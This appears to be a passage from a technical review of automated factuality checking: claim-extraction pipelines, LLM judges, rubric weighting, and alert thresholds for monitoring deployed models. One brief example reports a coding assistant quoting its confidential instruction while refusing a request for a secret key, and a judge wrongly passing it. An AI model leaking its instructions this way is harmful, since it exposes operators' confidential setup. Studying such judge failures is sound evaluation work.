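| Biographies by | Human score | Inst-LLaMA pair: score | Inst-LLaMA pair: F1 | ChatGPT: score | ChatGPT: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5 | 41.1 | 83.2 | 47.6 | 87.5 |
| ChatGPT | 58.3 | 58.7 | 70.5 | 65.1 | 80.2 |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5 | 61.6 | 53.3 | 72.3 | 65.8 |

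ChatGPT was better than the Inst-LLaMA pair at verifying individual claims for all three systems, but its overall scores were further from the human scores for two of them. The paper's headline error rate of under 2% depends on using the pair for the first two systems and ChatGPT for PerplexityAI. Without a human score for a new system, an evaluator can't know which verifier to choose. If the same verifier is used for all three systems, the largest error is 6.8 points with ChatGPT and 9.9 with the pair. Labelling claims at random gives every system a score of 50%, which is within 8.3 points of the human score for the first two systems.

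The published figures are also enough to roughly reconstruct the mistakes on ChatGPT's biographies, if the average scores, which weight each biography equally, also hold for all the claims pooled together.

| Verifier | Unsupported claims passed, per 100 claims | Supported claims rejected, per 100 claims | Total mistakes | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inst-LLaMA pair | 12 | 12 | 24 | +0.4 points |
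| ChatGPT | 11 | 4 | 15 | +6.8 points |

The pair misjudged almost a quarter of the claims, yet its score was nearly perfect. ChatGPT made far fewer mistakes, but most were in the same direction.

This balance was partly luck, because it depended on ChatGPT's true precision. The reconstructed counts give the pair a sensitivity of about 0.79 and a specificity of about 0.70, and at those rates its two kinds of mistake cancel when true precision is 59%, almost exactly ChatGPT's. At PerplexityAI's true precision, the same rates would produce a score of about 65%. The pair gave PerplexityAI a lower score than that, so the pair's error rates must also have differed between systems. These errors shrank the 13-point gap between ChatGPT and PerplexityAI to 3 points, although the order of the three systems stayed correct.

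Most of the mistakes began before verification. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims that ChatGPT had misjudged. In 70% of them, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence either way. In another 17%, other passages led the model to the wrong judgment. It had the right passage but still misjudged the claim in only one case (3%). The F1 test did not measure extraction errors because it used claims that annotators had already corrected.

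### SAFE and the disputed labels

In 2024, Wei and colleagues compared the verdicts of SAFE, which uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia, with about 16,000 of the human labels from FActScore. The verdicts matched the labels on 72% of claims. The researchers then checked 100 of the disagreements themselves and judged SAFE right in 76 and the annotators right in 19.

If SAFE and the annotators were right whenever they agreed, SAFE would be right about 93% of the time and the annotators about 77%. These are upper limits, because the researchers rechecked only disagreements and would have missed any mistake that both made. The comparison also put the annotators at a disadvantage, because under FActScore's instructions they had to reject anything they couldn't find in Wikipedia, so a true claim with support elsewhere on the web would count as a human error.

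SAFE's reliance on short search results also causes mistakes. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes a case where repetitive results led SAFE to accept the false claim that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations. BAFE, a competing pipeline that agreed with human annotators more often than SAFE did, judged the claim correctly with a single search.

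### Extracting and verifying in one call

More recent pipelines connect the steps differently to try to limit error propagation. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) merged claim extraction and verification in *VeriFastScore*. The pipeline they started from, VeriScore, needs about 60 model calls and searches for a typical answer. VeriFastScore searches once for each sentence, puts all the results in one prompt with the answer, and uses a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to list and label the claims in a single call.

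VeriFastScore avoids passing claims to a verifier without their context. For example, from a sentence about the challenges of a rainforest, VeriScore extracted the claim that navigating a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms. VeriFastScore correctly attributed the rainstorms to unpredictable weather.

The main test of VeriFastScore measures agreement with VeriScore, not with people. VeriScore also supplied the training labels, so VeriFastScore could have learned VeriScore's mistakes. VeriFastScore reproduced 66% of VeriScore's claims with the same label, gave 17.6% a different label and missed 15%. The two pipelines' scores correlated at 0.80 across answers and 0.94 across systems. As with FActScore, there were many differences on single claims but much closer agreement on averages. The only human check, a review of 401 claims from 21 answers, found no invented claims but found that 29%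 of the answers had missing ones.

The 6.6-fold increase in speed clearly comes from having fewer steps, but merging the steps without training makes the results inaccurate. When Rajendhran and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same task with three worked examples, its scores correlated with VeriScore's at only 0.33, and it extracted no claims from about 29% of the answers.

### Larger chunks and whole web pages

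*FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the steps separate but changes each of them. Its extractor reads a chunk of many sentences, or the whole answer, instead of one sentence at a time. It also gives each claim an early verdict based on what the model already knows. If that verdict is definite and the model assigns it a high enough probability, the pipeline does not search for evidence on the claim. For the other claims, it downloads whole web pages, which average about 7,000 words, and passes the most relevant parts to the verifier, whereas earlier pipelines used search snippets of about 24 words.

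The test set has 400 answers from four models to 100 questions. Ten annotators corrected the claim lists and verdicts, which gave a human count of claims for each answer. Wan and colleagues used this count in place of the fixed $K$ in F1@K and penalised both too many and too few supported claims. FaStFact scored 0.780 overall, compared with a human score of 0.792. The results are much less even across the five sources of questions.

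| Source of questions | Human score | FaStFact's score | Difference | Verdicts that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | 0.901 | 0.858 | −0.043 | 95.6% |
| Factcheck-Bench | 0.802 | 0.776 | −0.026 | 91.8% |
| FActScore biographies | 0.522 | 0.677 | +0.155 | 87.5% |
| HelloBench | 0.889 | 0.774 | −0.115 | 96.0% |
| LongFact | 0.833 | 0.808 | −0.025 | 93.4% |
| All | 0.792 | 0.780 | −0.012 | 92.9% |

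The average error per source is about 0.07, six times the overall figure, because one large overestimate offsets four underestimates in the overall figure. An evaluator who used FaStFact only for biographies would get scores that are much too high. Agreement on verdicts is highest on HelloBench, but the score error there is the second largest. FaStFact's claim count is furthest from the human count on HelloBench, by 5.7 claims per answer, which probably explains much of the error.

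The other pipelines were all too lenient on the full test set. VeriScore scored 0.899 and SAFE scored 0.960. Given how the score works, SAFE must have passed at least 92% of claims on average, while annotators marked about 80% as supported.

This comparison favours FaStFact, because the annotators worked by editing its output. They left about 15 claims per answer unchanged, removed 1.2, added 2.2 and reworded 0.9. If they had started from SAFE's lists, they might well have ended up with more claims, each smaller. Seeing FaStFact's verdicts first may also have influenced their own.

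All the pipelines used the same underlying model, so the gain can't come from a stronger model. Larger chunks explain part of it. When Wan and colleagues varied the chunk size, the number of claims came closest to the human count with chunks of 28 sentences or more, which is nearly a whole answer. Larger chunks also required fewer extraction calls.

The case for better evidence rests mainly on one example. For the claim that the smartphone market grew 27% annually from 2010 to 2015, VeriScore's snippets contained only scattered growth figures, and its verifier answered "not enough evidence". FaStFact found a page with yearly sales, which imply growth of about 37% a year, and correctly answered "refuted". But both labels count as unsupported, so the better evidence would not have changed the score. Better evidence also can't help with claims that FaStFact decides before searching. When Wan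 and colleagues later ran it on 13 models, these made up 58% to 78% of claims, depending on the model.

### Repairing claims before verification

*VeriFact* adds a step in which three models check SAFE's extracted claims for missing context and omitted relations. If any model flags a problem, VeriFact rewrites the claim or adds a new one.

The pipeline uses three models because each is unreliable alone. Their average chance-corrected agreement with human annotators was only 0.33. Together they caught 89% of the incomplete claims and 85% of the missing ones. The false alarms matter less because a rewritten claim can still be correct.

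To test the repair, annotators reviewed 1,168 extracted claims from answers chosen because SAFE had done badly on them, and wrote out the claims each list should contain. VeriFact's claims covered 87.1% of the human-written ones, compared with 77.5% for SAFE. The share of incomplete claims fell from 56.7% to 22.5%. GPT-4o measured that share with VeriFact's fault-finding prompt and is also one of VeriFact's three models, so the comparison is somewhat circular. But when Qwen 2.5 32B flagged faults alone, coverage was still 85.4% and 26.7% of claims were incomplete. Most of the gain therefore comes from the repair step and doesn't depend on GPT-4o or on combining several models.

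The human repairs also changed verdicts. The same verifier gave 24.9% of the repaired claims a different label from the one it had given their incomplete versions. Fewer claims were labelled supported and more were labelled contradicted, so incomplete claims had been inflating the scores.

The effect on an ordinary answer is probably small. In an earlier sample of 451 claims, annotators found that 12.7% of SAFE's claims were incomplete. If a quarter of those changed label, about 3 in every 100 claims would change. The experiment shows that extraction errors spread, but it doesn't show how much closer the repaired pipeline comes to human judgment, because nobody compared the new verdicts with human ones.

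#### Measuring what an answer leaves out

VeriFact also uses lists of reference facts to measure omissions. For 447 questions from Reddit, the facts come from highly rated human answers. For another 649 questions, they come from the answers of four models, including GPT-4o, after VeriFact checked them. An answer's recall is the share of these facts that it covers. One answer correctly said that the US had no federal official language but gave no reason, although the question asked for one. Its precision was 100% and its recall 34%.

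Measured recall depends heavily on the choice of reference. On the questions with model-written references, GPT-4o's recall was 77.1%, compared with 64.1% for Qwen 2.5 72B, which had contributed none of the facts. On the Reddit questions, the figures were 16.5% and 16.3%. The researchers warn that the contributing models' scores may be inflated, and the much smaller gap on the Reddit questions suggests that they are.

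### Training an extractor for its verifier

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* trains only the extractor and keeps the rest of the pipeline and the evidence the same. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model first learns to imitate claim lists written by a 405-billion-parameter Llama. It then generates different lists and is rewarded for correct formatting, for claims that a larger model rates as well formed, and for a final verdict that matches the human label. MiniCheck produces that verdict from the claims, and the reward is higher when MiniCheck is both correct and confident.

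The trained extractor reached an average macro-F1 of 71.75% across six human-labelled test settings. The same model with the same prompt but no training reached 69.17%, and the untrained 405-billion-parameter model reached 71.07%. The gain therefore required a stronger model for training but not for running the pipeline.

The average combines different results for two kinds of text. In the four settings that use biographies by ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, the same kind of text as in the reward training, training raised macro-F1 from 71.6% to 76.0% on average. On the two sets of whole answers, FELM and BingChat, it lowered macro-F1 from 64.3% to 63.2%. There is therefore good evidence that training adapts an extractor to one kind of text, but little evidence that it improves extraction in general.

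The paper also tested the parts of the training separately. The table shows macro-F1 in percent for single sentences from PerplexityAI's biographies and for the answers in FELM.

| Training | PerplexityAI sentences | FELM answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 68.6 |
| Imitation only | 71.6 | 66.4 |
| Format and verifier rewards only | 72.7 | 64.9 |
| Imitation and all three rewards | 73.2 | 67.2 |

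Imitating the larger model accounts for about 4 of the 5.7 points gained on the biographies. Without imitation or the reward for well-formed claims, the extractor produced fewer, coarser claims. These worked well with the verifier on familiar text but gave the worst results on FELM. An evaluator who trains an extractor this way should test it on a kind of text that was not in the training data.

The choice of verifier matters more than training the extractor. With ClearCheck instead of MiniCheck as the verifier, the trained extractor did better than the untrained one in five of the six settings. But on BingChat, where answers produce more than 30 claims, the switch lowered macro-F1 from 59.2% to 18.7%. ClearCheck gives very confident scores, which makes the harmonic mean very strict on long answers.

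### One agent for the whole task

Zheng and colleagues replaced the fixed sequence of steps with a single trained model, EAVer. It lists the claims, groups those about the same person or subject, and rates its confidence in each. If it is highly confident about every claim in a group, it judges them from memory. Otherwise it searches, writes a short note on the results and uses that note to judge the whole group. The team trained it to do this on 1,447 worked examples, which Claude Opus 4.8 wrote with access to the correct labels.

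The most useful test is on 6,954 claims from FaStFact's human-annotated answers, which were not used in training. All the older pipelines in the table used GPT-4.1 except VeriFastScore, which has its own model. Search counts are averages over this test and one other.

| Method | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no search | 0 | 54.3% | 89.7% |
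| GPT-4.1, no search | 0 | 70.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 72.2% | 42.1% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.6% | 47.4% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1% | 65.6% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9% | 50.3% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 69.3% | 48.1% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0% | 36.3% |
| EAVer (based on Qwen3-8B) | 3.1 | 74.1% | 35.9% |

GPT-4.1 had a higher macro-F1 in a single call without search than in any of the four pipelines built on it. The pipelines other than SAFE caught more unsupported claims, so their lower macro-F1 must come from wrongly rejecting more supported ones. On the other test set, which uses VeriScore's labels, all four pipelines beat GPT-4.1 alone. VeriFastScore did better than VeriScore against human labels even though it runs on a much smaller model.

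Training and search together raised Qwen3-8B's macro-F1 by almost 20 points. Zheng and colleagues did not test the trained model without search, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. Removing the grouping, the confidence rule or the reuse of notes lowered the score by only 1.6 to 2.2 points, but each removal also led to more searches.

The underlying model matters more than any of these components. When Zheng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B the same way, it reached 66.5% and passed 58.5% of unsupported claims. VeriFastScore is based on the same Llama model, so this is the fairest comparison between the two designs. EAVer's macro-F1 is only 1.5 points higher, and it passes far more unsupported claims. Its clearest advantage is that it runs few searches.

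Skipping the search also leads to errors. On the other test set, EAVer's verdicts were wrong for 15% of its high-confidence claims.

Comparing average scores would hide most of EAVer's remaining mistakes, because wrongly accepted claims partly cancel out wrongly rejected ones. If 80% of claims are supported, roughly the share in the full benchmark, EAVer's results imply that it wrongly rejects about 13% of supported claims. It would then misjudge about 18 of every 100 claims, but its average score would be 77%, only 3 points too low.

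### Errors from matching the claims

These claim-level results depend on yet another step. A pipeline and an annotator rarely write identical claims, so the evaluator has to decide which ones correspond. Zheng and colleagues use a measure of string similarity,

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2M}{T},$$

where $M$ is the number of characters in the stretches that two claims share and $T$ is the total number of characters in both. A pair can match if its similarity is at least 0.5, and each claim can be used only once. The table applies the measure to claims about Ilse Marrow.

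| Human claim | Pipeline's claim | Same meaning? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilse Marrow led two expeditions to Nepal | Ilse Marrow led an expedition to Nepal | No | 0.92 |
| Ilse Marrow was born in 1904 | Ilse Marrow was born in Perth | No | 0.84 |
| Ilse Marrow wrote a book called Alpine Mosses | The author of Alpine Mosses is Ilse Marrow | Yes | 0.44 |

The rule accepts the two wrong pairs and rejects the right one. In the first pair, the human claim is unsupported, but the encyclopedia article supports the pipeline's version. A verifier that correctly passes "an expedition" is therefore marked wrong because of the extractor's mistake, while one that wrongly rejects it is marked right.

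Even a few wrongly paired claims can distort the results. Suppose a verifier makes no mistakes, but one pair in ten joins unrelated claims, and 80% of the pipeline's claims are supported. The verifier will then appear to pass about 8% of unsupported claims.

Missed pairs cause a different problem, because Zheng and colleagues score verdicts only on matched claims. Extraction F1, which combines the shares of pipeline claims and human claims that are matched, was 74.2% for EAVer but only 31.0% for FActScore. If FActScore listed twice as many claims as the annotators, fewer than half of the human claims were matched. Its macro-F1 then covers only those claims, and the two methods' verdicts are scored on different claims. The human lists also began as FaStFact's output, so a pipeline that divides text differently will match fewer of them even if its claims are good.

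A language model can recognise paraphrases that string similarity misses. Rajendhran and colleagues tested how often VeriFastScore's claims and labels matched VeriScore's when evidence was retrieved for each claim. The match rate was 23.7% when the wording had to be identical and 71.6% when GPT-4o-mini did the matching. The true rate is probably much closer to 71.6%, but GPT-4o-mini can also make mistakes, particularly when two claims differ by a single qualifier.

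An evaluator can avoid matching by having people label the pipeline's own claims. This measures the verifier cleanly, but people have to label a new list for every extractor. They also have to read the original answer to find what the list leaves out.

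## Rubric grading and the monitoring of live systems

Rubric grading needs no claim extraction, but mistakes in the criteria affect the total score much as extraction errors do. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, specify that a grader should be able to check each criterion separately and that the criteria should be independent of each other, though independence is harder to achieve.

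### Missing, overlapping and badly weighted criteria

Suppose an evaluator grades biographies of Ilse Marrow on ten equally weighted criteria. Three of them are that every statement agrees with the encyclopedia, that the account of her fieldwork is accurate, and that nothing would mislead a reader. Biography A's only flaw is that it reports two expeditions to Nepal instead of one, but this error makes it fail all three criteria. Biography B contains no false statements but fails two criteria, one for leaving out her birthplace and one for leaving out her book.

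| Rubric | A: one false statement | B: two omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Ten criteria, three of which overlap | 7/10 = 0.70 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| The three merged into one | 7/8 = 0.88 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| The three left out | 7/7 = 1.00 | 5/7 = 0.71 |

The overlap gives accuracy 30% of the total, although nobody chose that weight. An evaluator may reasonably penalize a false statement more than two omissions, but should set that weight deliberately. Overlap also magnifies the verifier's mistakes. If the verifier misreads the passage about Nepal in a correct biography, the biography can fail three criteria at once.

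Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, looked for bad weights in 60 rubrics that human experts had written for tests of AI agents. They calculated the share of the total score an answer keeps if it fails only the lowest-weighted essential criterion. The average was 95%, so such an answer would usually pass if the pass mark were 90%. In 10 of the 48 rubrics whose weights they could compare with a ranking of the criteria, the less essential criteria tended to carry more weight.

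However, the panel that decided which criteria were essential was GPT-5.5 playing five expert personas. The ten "backwards" rubrics are therefore cases where the model disagreed with human experts, and the experts may have been right.

Finding such faults automatically is difficult. Aich and colleagues deliberately damaged the rubrics, for instance by deleting, duplicating or merging criteria, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault. It was right 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. A simple classifier based on 17 numerical measures reached 75.0%, but it compared each damaged rubric with its undamaged original, which an evaluator wouldn't have.

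### Recursive rubric decomposition

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents recursive rubric decomposition, a method intended to prevent these faults while a model is writing the rubric.

1. A model reads the prompt and eight sample answers, then drafts criteria.
2. If more than two of the samples meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones, because a criterion that most answers meet does little to tell them apart.
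3. One filter removes criteria that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's. Another removes criteria that largely repeat existing ones.
4. The cycle stops once the filters have rejected 15 proposals.

On one benchmark, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20. A final step lowers the weights of criteria whose verdicts tend to agree. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the verdicts, the weights are $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. For $m$ criteria with unit variance, a correlation of $\rho$ with each other and none with the rest, this gives each a weight of

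$$w = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}}.$$

Three criteria that almost always agree therefore get a combined weight of about 1.7 instead of 3. In the Marrow example, biography A would score 0.80 and biography B 0.77, the same order as when the criteria are merged. But the single error still counts 1.7 times as much as it would under one criterion, so the weights reduce the extra penalty without removing it.

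The table shows the percentage of pairs in which a judge picked the better answer. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers to difficult questions, and PPE has about 10,200 pairs with human preferences.

| Criteria | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
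| Written after reading sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Recursive, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| Recursive, adjusted weights | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Both judges did worse with criteria written from the prompt alone than with no criteria, and on JudgeBench they did worse than chance. Ties may explain part of this, because an answer wins only if its total is strictly higher, and two answers can easily meet the same few broad criteria. If so, longer rubrics help partly by breaking ties.

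Reading the sample answers accounts for 11.2 points of GPT-4o's headline 17.7-point gain on JudgeBench. Splitting and filtering add 3.2 points, and the adjusted weights add 3.3. Half of the samples came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model than GPT-4o. When GPT-4o wrote all the samples itself, the full method reached only 62.3%. The PPE results are better evidence for the method itself, because the samples alone didn't help there, while splitting and filtering added 6.5 points.

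*Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) used filtered criteria to rank 16 models on 1,000 conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. When each of three judges gave every answer one overall score, the two judges that differed most gave the same rank to only 7 of the 16 models. The number rose to 14 with yes-or-no criteria, and to all 16 after filters removed 34.9% of those criteria. The filters relied on the same judges' verdicts on the same models, so agreement on new models may be lower.

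Agreement between judges is also not evidence that they are right. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model split rubrics into small criteria and reworded the parts that caused disagreement. This increased the judges' agreement with each other but not their agreement with people.

### Accuracy by criterion

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) is open-source software that sends each criterion to the judge in a separate call. Rao and Callison-Burch tested it on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with reference labels for six criteria. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, matched the label for factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion, in 87.0% of cases. For satisfaction, helpfulness, naturalness and specificity, which use ordered scales, it matched the label exactly in 38% to 58% of cases and was within one level in 85% to 93%.

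An accuracy figure for a criterion can also hide one-sided errors. The judge was right about response length 81.0% of the time, but recognised 70% of the answers that were too short and only 14% of those that were too long. If verbose answers became more common, its accuracy on this criterion would fall sharply even though the judge hadn't changed. The reference labels are imperfect too, since a second annotation of 50 conversations agreed with them only moderately well (chance-corrected agreement of 0.69).

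On RiceChem, a set of chemistry exam answers marked by teaching assistants, the same judge got 78.0% of 819 criterion verdicts right. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised this to 80.7%, correcting 54 verdicts but making 32 correct ones wrong. An older, much smaller model trained on the teaching assistants' marks reached 86.8%, so an evaluator who already has many human labels may do better by training a verifier on them.

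Another test had two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, grade research reports against 931 criteria written by AI researchers. The judges gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time. OpenAI's research agent scored 0.62 with Claude and 0.77 with Gemini. Because the reports and criteria were identical, the gap comes entirely from verification. Both judges still ranked the three systems in the same order.

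### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once

When a grader makes a separate call for each criterion, a good impression on one should be less likely to influence the verdict on the next. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, September 2026) tested whether separate calls make verdicts more accurate. Three inexpensive judges graded 5,003 text-criterion pairs, first with one criterion per call and then with the whole rubric in one call. Even in the second condition, the judges gave a verdict on each criterion rather than one on the whole text.

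The texts came from nine panels, which are samples of public datasets with human labels. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the judge read the whole rubric at once. Bold marks changes whose 95% interval excludes zero.

| Panel | Texts | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | chemistry answers | −0.9 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
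| HealthBench | health advice | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| ELLIPSE | essays by English learners | **+5.9** | **+6.1** | −1.5 |
| FED-Turn | single dialogue turns | +3.0 | +0.5 | −1.3 |
| FED-Dialogue | whole dialogues | 0.0 | −2.6 | +3.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | assistant replies | 0.0 | **−4.5** | +2.5 |
| LFQA | long answers to questions | **−5.3** | −1.4 | +2.6 |
| USR-TC | replies in chats on a topic | −1.1 | 0.0 | +1.5 |
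| USR-PC | replies in chats with a persona | −2.7 | −2.3 | −0.3 |

Of the 27 changes, 4 were clearly different from zero, 16 counted as parity (a 90% interval within 5 points of zero) and 7 were inconclusive. All three judges were at parity on RiceChem, where an answer is graded on almost seven criteria on average.

The gains on ELLIPSE are the most reliable of the four clear changes, but they don't show that reading the whole rubric improves judgment in general. With separate calls, Luna gave the correct level 14.1% of the time, because it rated the essays 1.28 levels too low on average. Reading the whole rubric reduced this shortfall to 1.05 levels. Luna became more accurate on syntax and vocabulary but less accurate on cohesion. Without ELLIPSE, the pooled changes were −0.5, −0.7 and +1.2 points, none distinguishable from zero.

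Separate calls therefore have no general advantage in accuracy for these judges and texts. Using one call per text cut the number of requests from 5,003 to 1,021 and the cost by 45% for Luna, 44% for Gemini and 19% for DeepSeek. The savings are smaller than the drop in requests mainly because a judge still has to reason about each criterion. The two runs were eight days apart, so an unannounced model update could have affected the comparison.

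The result of the September comparison may not hold for longer texts. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, found that grading several criteria in one call takes less effort but is less accurate. They used research reports averaging 7,100 tokens and logs of coding agents averaging 49,400, far longer than the texts in the September comparison. Grading each criterion in a separate call is probably still worthwhile for texts of that length.

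Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef (2026), in *SESSE*, replaced a judge's single overall verdict with a set of sub-questions. The judge wrote the sub-questions based on its own past mistakes, then decided which of two answers was better by majority vote over them. On the pairs where the vote wasn't tied, accuracy fell from 94.5% with the single verdict to 93.3% with the vote for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 88.0% to 82.0% for Flash Lite and from 69.8% to 66.3% for a small Qwen model. Only the drop for Gemini 2.5 Flash was small enough to be due to chance.

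This is the opposite of the pattern with AlignScore, the weak verifier that gained from splitting. Qwen's best accuracy was the same when Gemini wrote the questions, so better questions wouldn't have helped. But Qwen's accuracy dropped beyond three questions per topic, because the extra questions mostly repeated one criterion and so gave that criterion more votes.

### When a combined score makes the decision

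Systems often act on a combined score without a person seeing it, for example by choosing which of several answers to send to a user. If that score is a sum, high scores on other components can make up for a factual failure. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) gives the example of a model asked to name the capital of the country that hosted the 2022 World Cup. The model reasons that Qatar hosted the tournament and that Dubai is the capital of Qatar, so it answers Dubai. The answer reads well and follows from the two statements, but the second is false.

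Their scoring formula has seven components, and factual support has a weight of 0.20. Suppose the Dubai answer scores 0.10 for factual support and 0.90 on the other six. Its total is

$$0.20 \times 0.10 + 0.80 \times 0.90 = 0.74,$$

so it beats a correct but clumsy answer that scores 0.70 on everything. A larger weight for factual support would fix this case, but not one where the other components differ by more. If factual support is a condition instead, an answer below the minimum can't win however well it does elsewhere. In the version that Zhang and colleagues tried first, an answer that scored below 0.5 for logic or factual support received the lower of those two scores as its total. The Dubai answer would get 0.10.

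Using this version as a reward for training a model produced no improvement over an ordinary method. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the distinction is lost when the components are recombined into a single number. They therefore applied the condition to the final choice between candidate answers, a method they call evidence-locked selection.

For questions with retrieved documents, the rule returns the most common candidate answer by default. It returns the judge's choice instead only if that choice appears word for word in the documents and the most common answer doesn't. If neither appears, the rule can return a newly derived answer, provided that answer appears in the documents. For arithmetic, the rule returns a newly derived answer if its calculation passes a check. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

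| Rule | Arithmetic (500 questions) | Document questions (300) | Final test (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 55.8 | 15.3 | 20.0 |
| Judge's favourite | 56.8 | 15.7 | 10.0 |
| Evidence-locked selection | 58.2 | 17.3 | 26.7 |

In the final test of 30 questions, a simple vote got 6 right, the same judge with full control got 3, and evidence-locked selection got 8. Evidence-locked selection kept the most common answer for 22 questions and never replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. But the methods differed by only a few correct answers, and both the judge and the model that wrote the candidates were small.

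The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the condition, because only evidence-locked selection could return newly derived answers. Four of its eight replacements in the final test were such answers, and the arithmetic gain depends entirely on them.

The condition's reliability also depends on the accuracy of the check. "Dubai" would pass if a retrieved document mentioned the city in any context, while a correct answer in different words would fail. A wrong verdict on factual support lowers an answer's score by at most that component's weight when the components are summed, but it can eliminate a correct answer when factual support is a condition.

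### Claim-level measures in system cards

AI developers publish system cards, which describe a new model's tests and known risks. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 reports how often the model made factual errors on prompts typical of ChatGPT use. A grading model with web access extracted claims from the answers and checked them for errors. The share of claims with errors was 65% lower for GPT-5's reasoning version than for o3, and the share of answers with a major error was 78% lower.

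To validate the grader, people independently judged the claims it had extracted and agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. A single agreement figure still leaves the error rate very uncertain. Suppose 10 of 100 claims are wrong and the grader gives the correct verdict on 75 of the 100. It could miss all ten errors and wrongly reject 15 correct claims, reporting 15 errors, or it could catch all ten and wrongly reject 25, reporting 35. Separate figures for sensitivity and specificity would distinguish these cases, but the card gives only the overall agreement.

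The validation also covered only claims the grader had extracted, so it couldn't detect any claims the grader had missed. OpenAI's later cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra also use claim-level or answer-level error rates. These rates are averages for comparing models, whereas a live monitor has to decide about each answer.

There is less public evidence on that task. The study of deployed transaction agents described earlier counted types of failure, not claims. The closest measurements with human labels come from Peng and colleagues, who tested 18 models on 2,458 pairs of a stored output and a criterion. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best balanced accuracy on research reports, at 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 had the best on coding logs, at 89.4%. Human annotators scored 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the logs against the final labels.

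In one reported error, a user asked a coding assistant for a secret key, and the assistant quoted a confidential instruction while refusing. The criterion was whether the assistant had avoided quoting its instructions, but the judge passed the response because the assistant had refused to reveal the key.

### False alarms on long answers

A monitor that alerts a human reviewer whenever the verifier rejects any claim in an answer is using the "all must pass" rule from the arithmetic of chained errors. False alarms therefore become more common as answers get longer. The table shows how often a fully correct answer triggers an alert if the verifier's mistakes are independent.

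| Claims in the answer | Sensitivity 95% | Sensitivity 99% | Sensitivity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 30 | 79% | 26% | 3% |
| 60 | 95% | 45% | 6% |

Human-level accuracy wouldn't solve the problem. If a monitor checked each coding log against ten criteria and judged 90.5% of them correctly, as the human annotators did, it would flag 63% of faultless logs.

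The operator can reduce false alarms by requiring more rejected claims before an alert. The next table assumes answers with 30 claims and the hypothetical verifier from earlier (95% sensitivity, 90% specificity).

| Rejected claims needed for an alert | False alarms on correct answers | Missed answers with one unsupported claim | Missed answers with three unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 2% | under 0.1% |
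| 2 | 45% | 26% | 1% |
| 3 | 19% | 60% | 8% |
| 4 | 6% | 84% | 35% |

A threshold of three works reasonably well for answers with several errors, but it misses most answers with only one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers contain one unsupported claim and the rest are correct. With a threshold of one, reviewers receive about 805 alerts, of which 98 are real. Raising the threshold to three reduces this to about 209 alerts, of which 40 are real, so about four in five are still false.

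Setting the threshold as a share of the claims stops false alarms from rising with length, but it makes single errors harder to catch. If an alert requires more than 10% of claims to fail, the false alarm rate falls from 9% for answers with 10 claims to 3% for those with 60. Over the same range, the monitor's miss rate for answers with one unsupported claim rises from 66% to 93%.

Having a second verifier check rejected claims is a better option if it makes different mistakes from the first. With two equally accurate and fully independent verifiers, alerting only when both reject a claim would produce false alarms on only 7% of correct 30-claim answers and miss 18% of 30-claim answers with one unsupported claim. But if the second verifier repeats half of the first one's wrong rejections, the false alarm rate rises to 53%.

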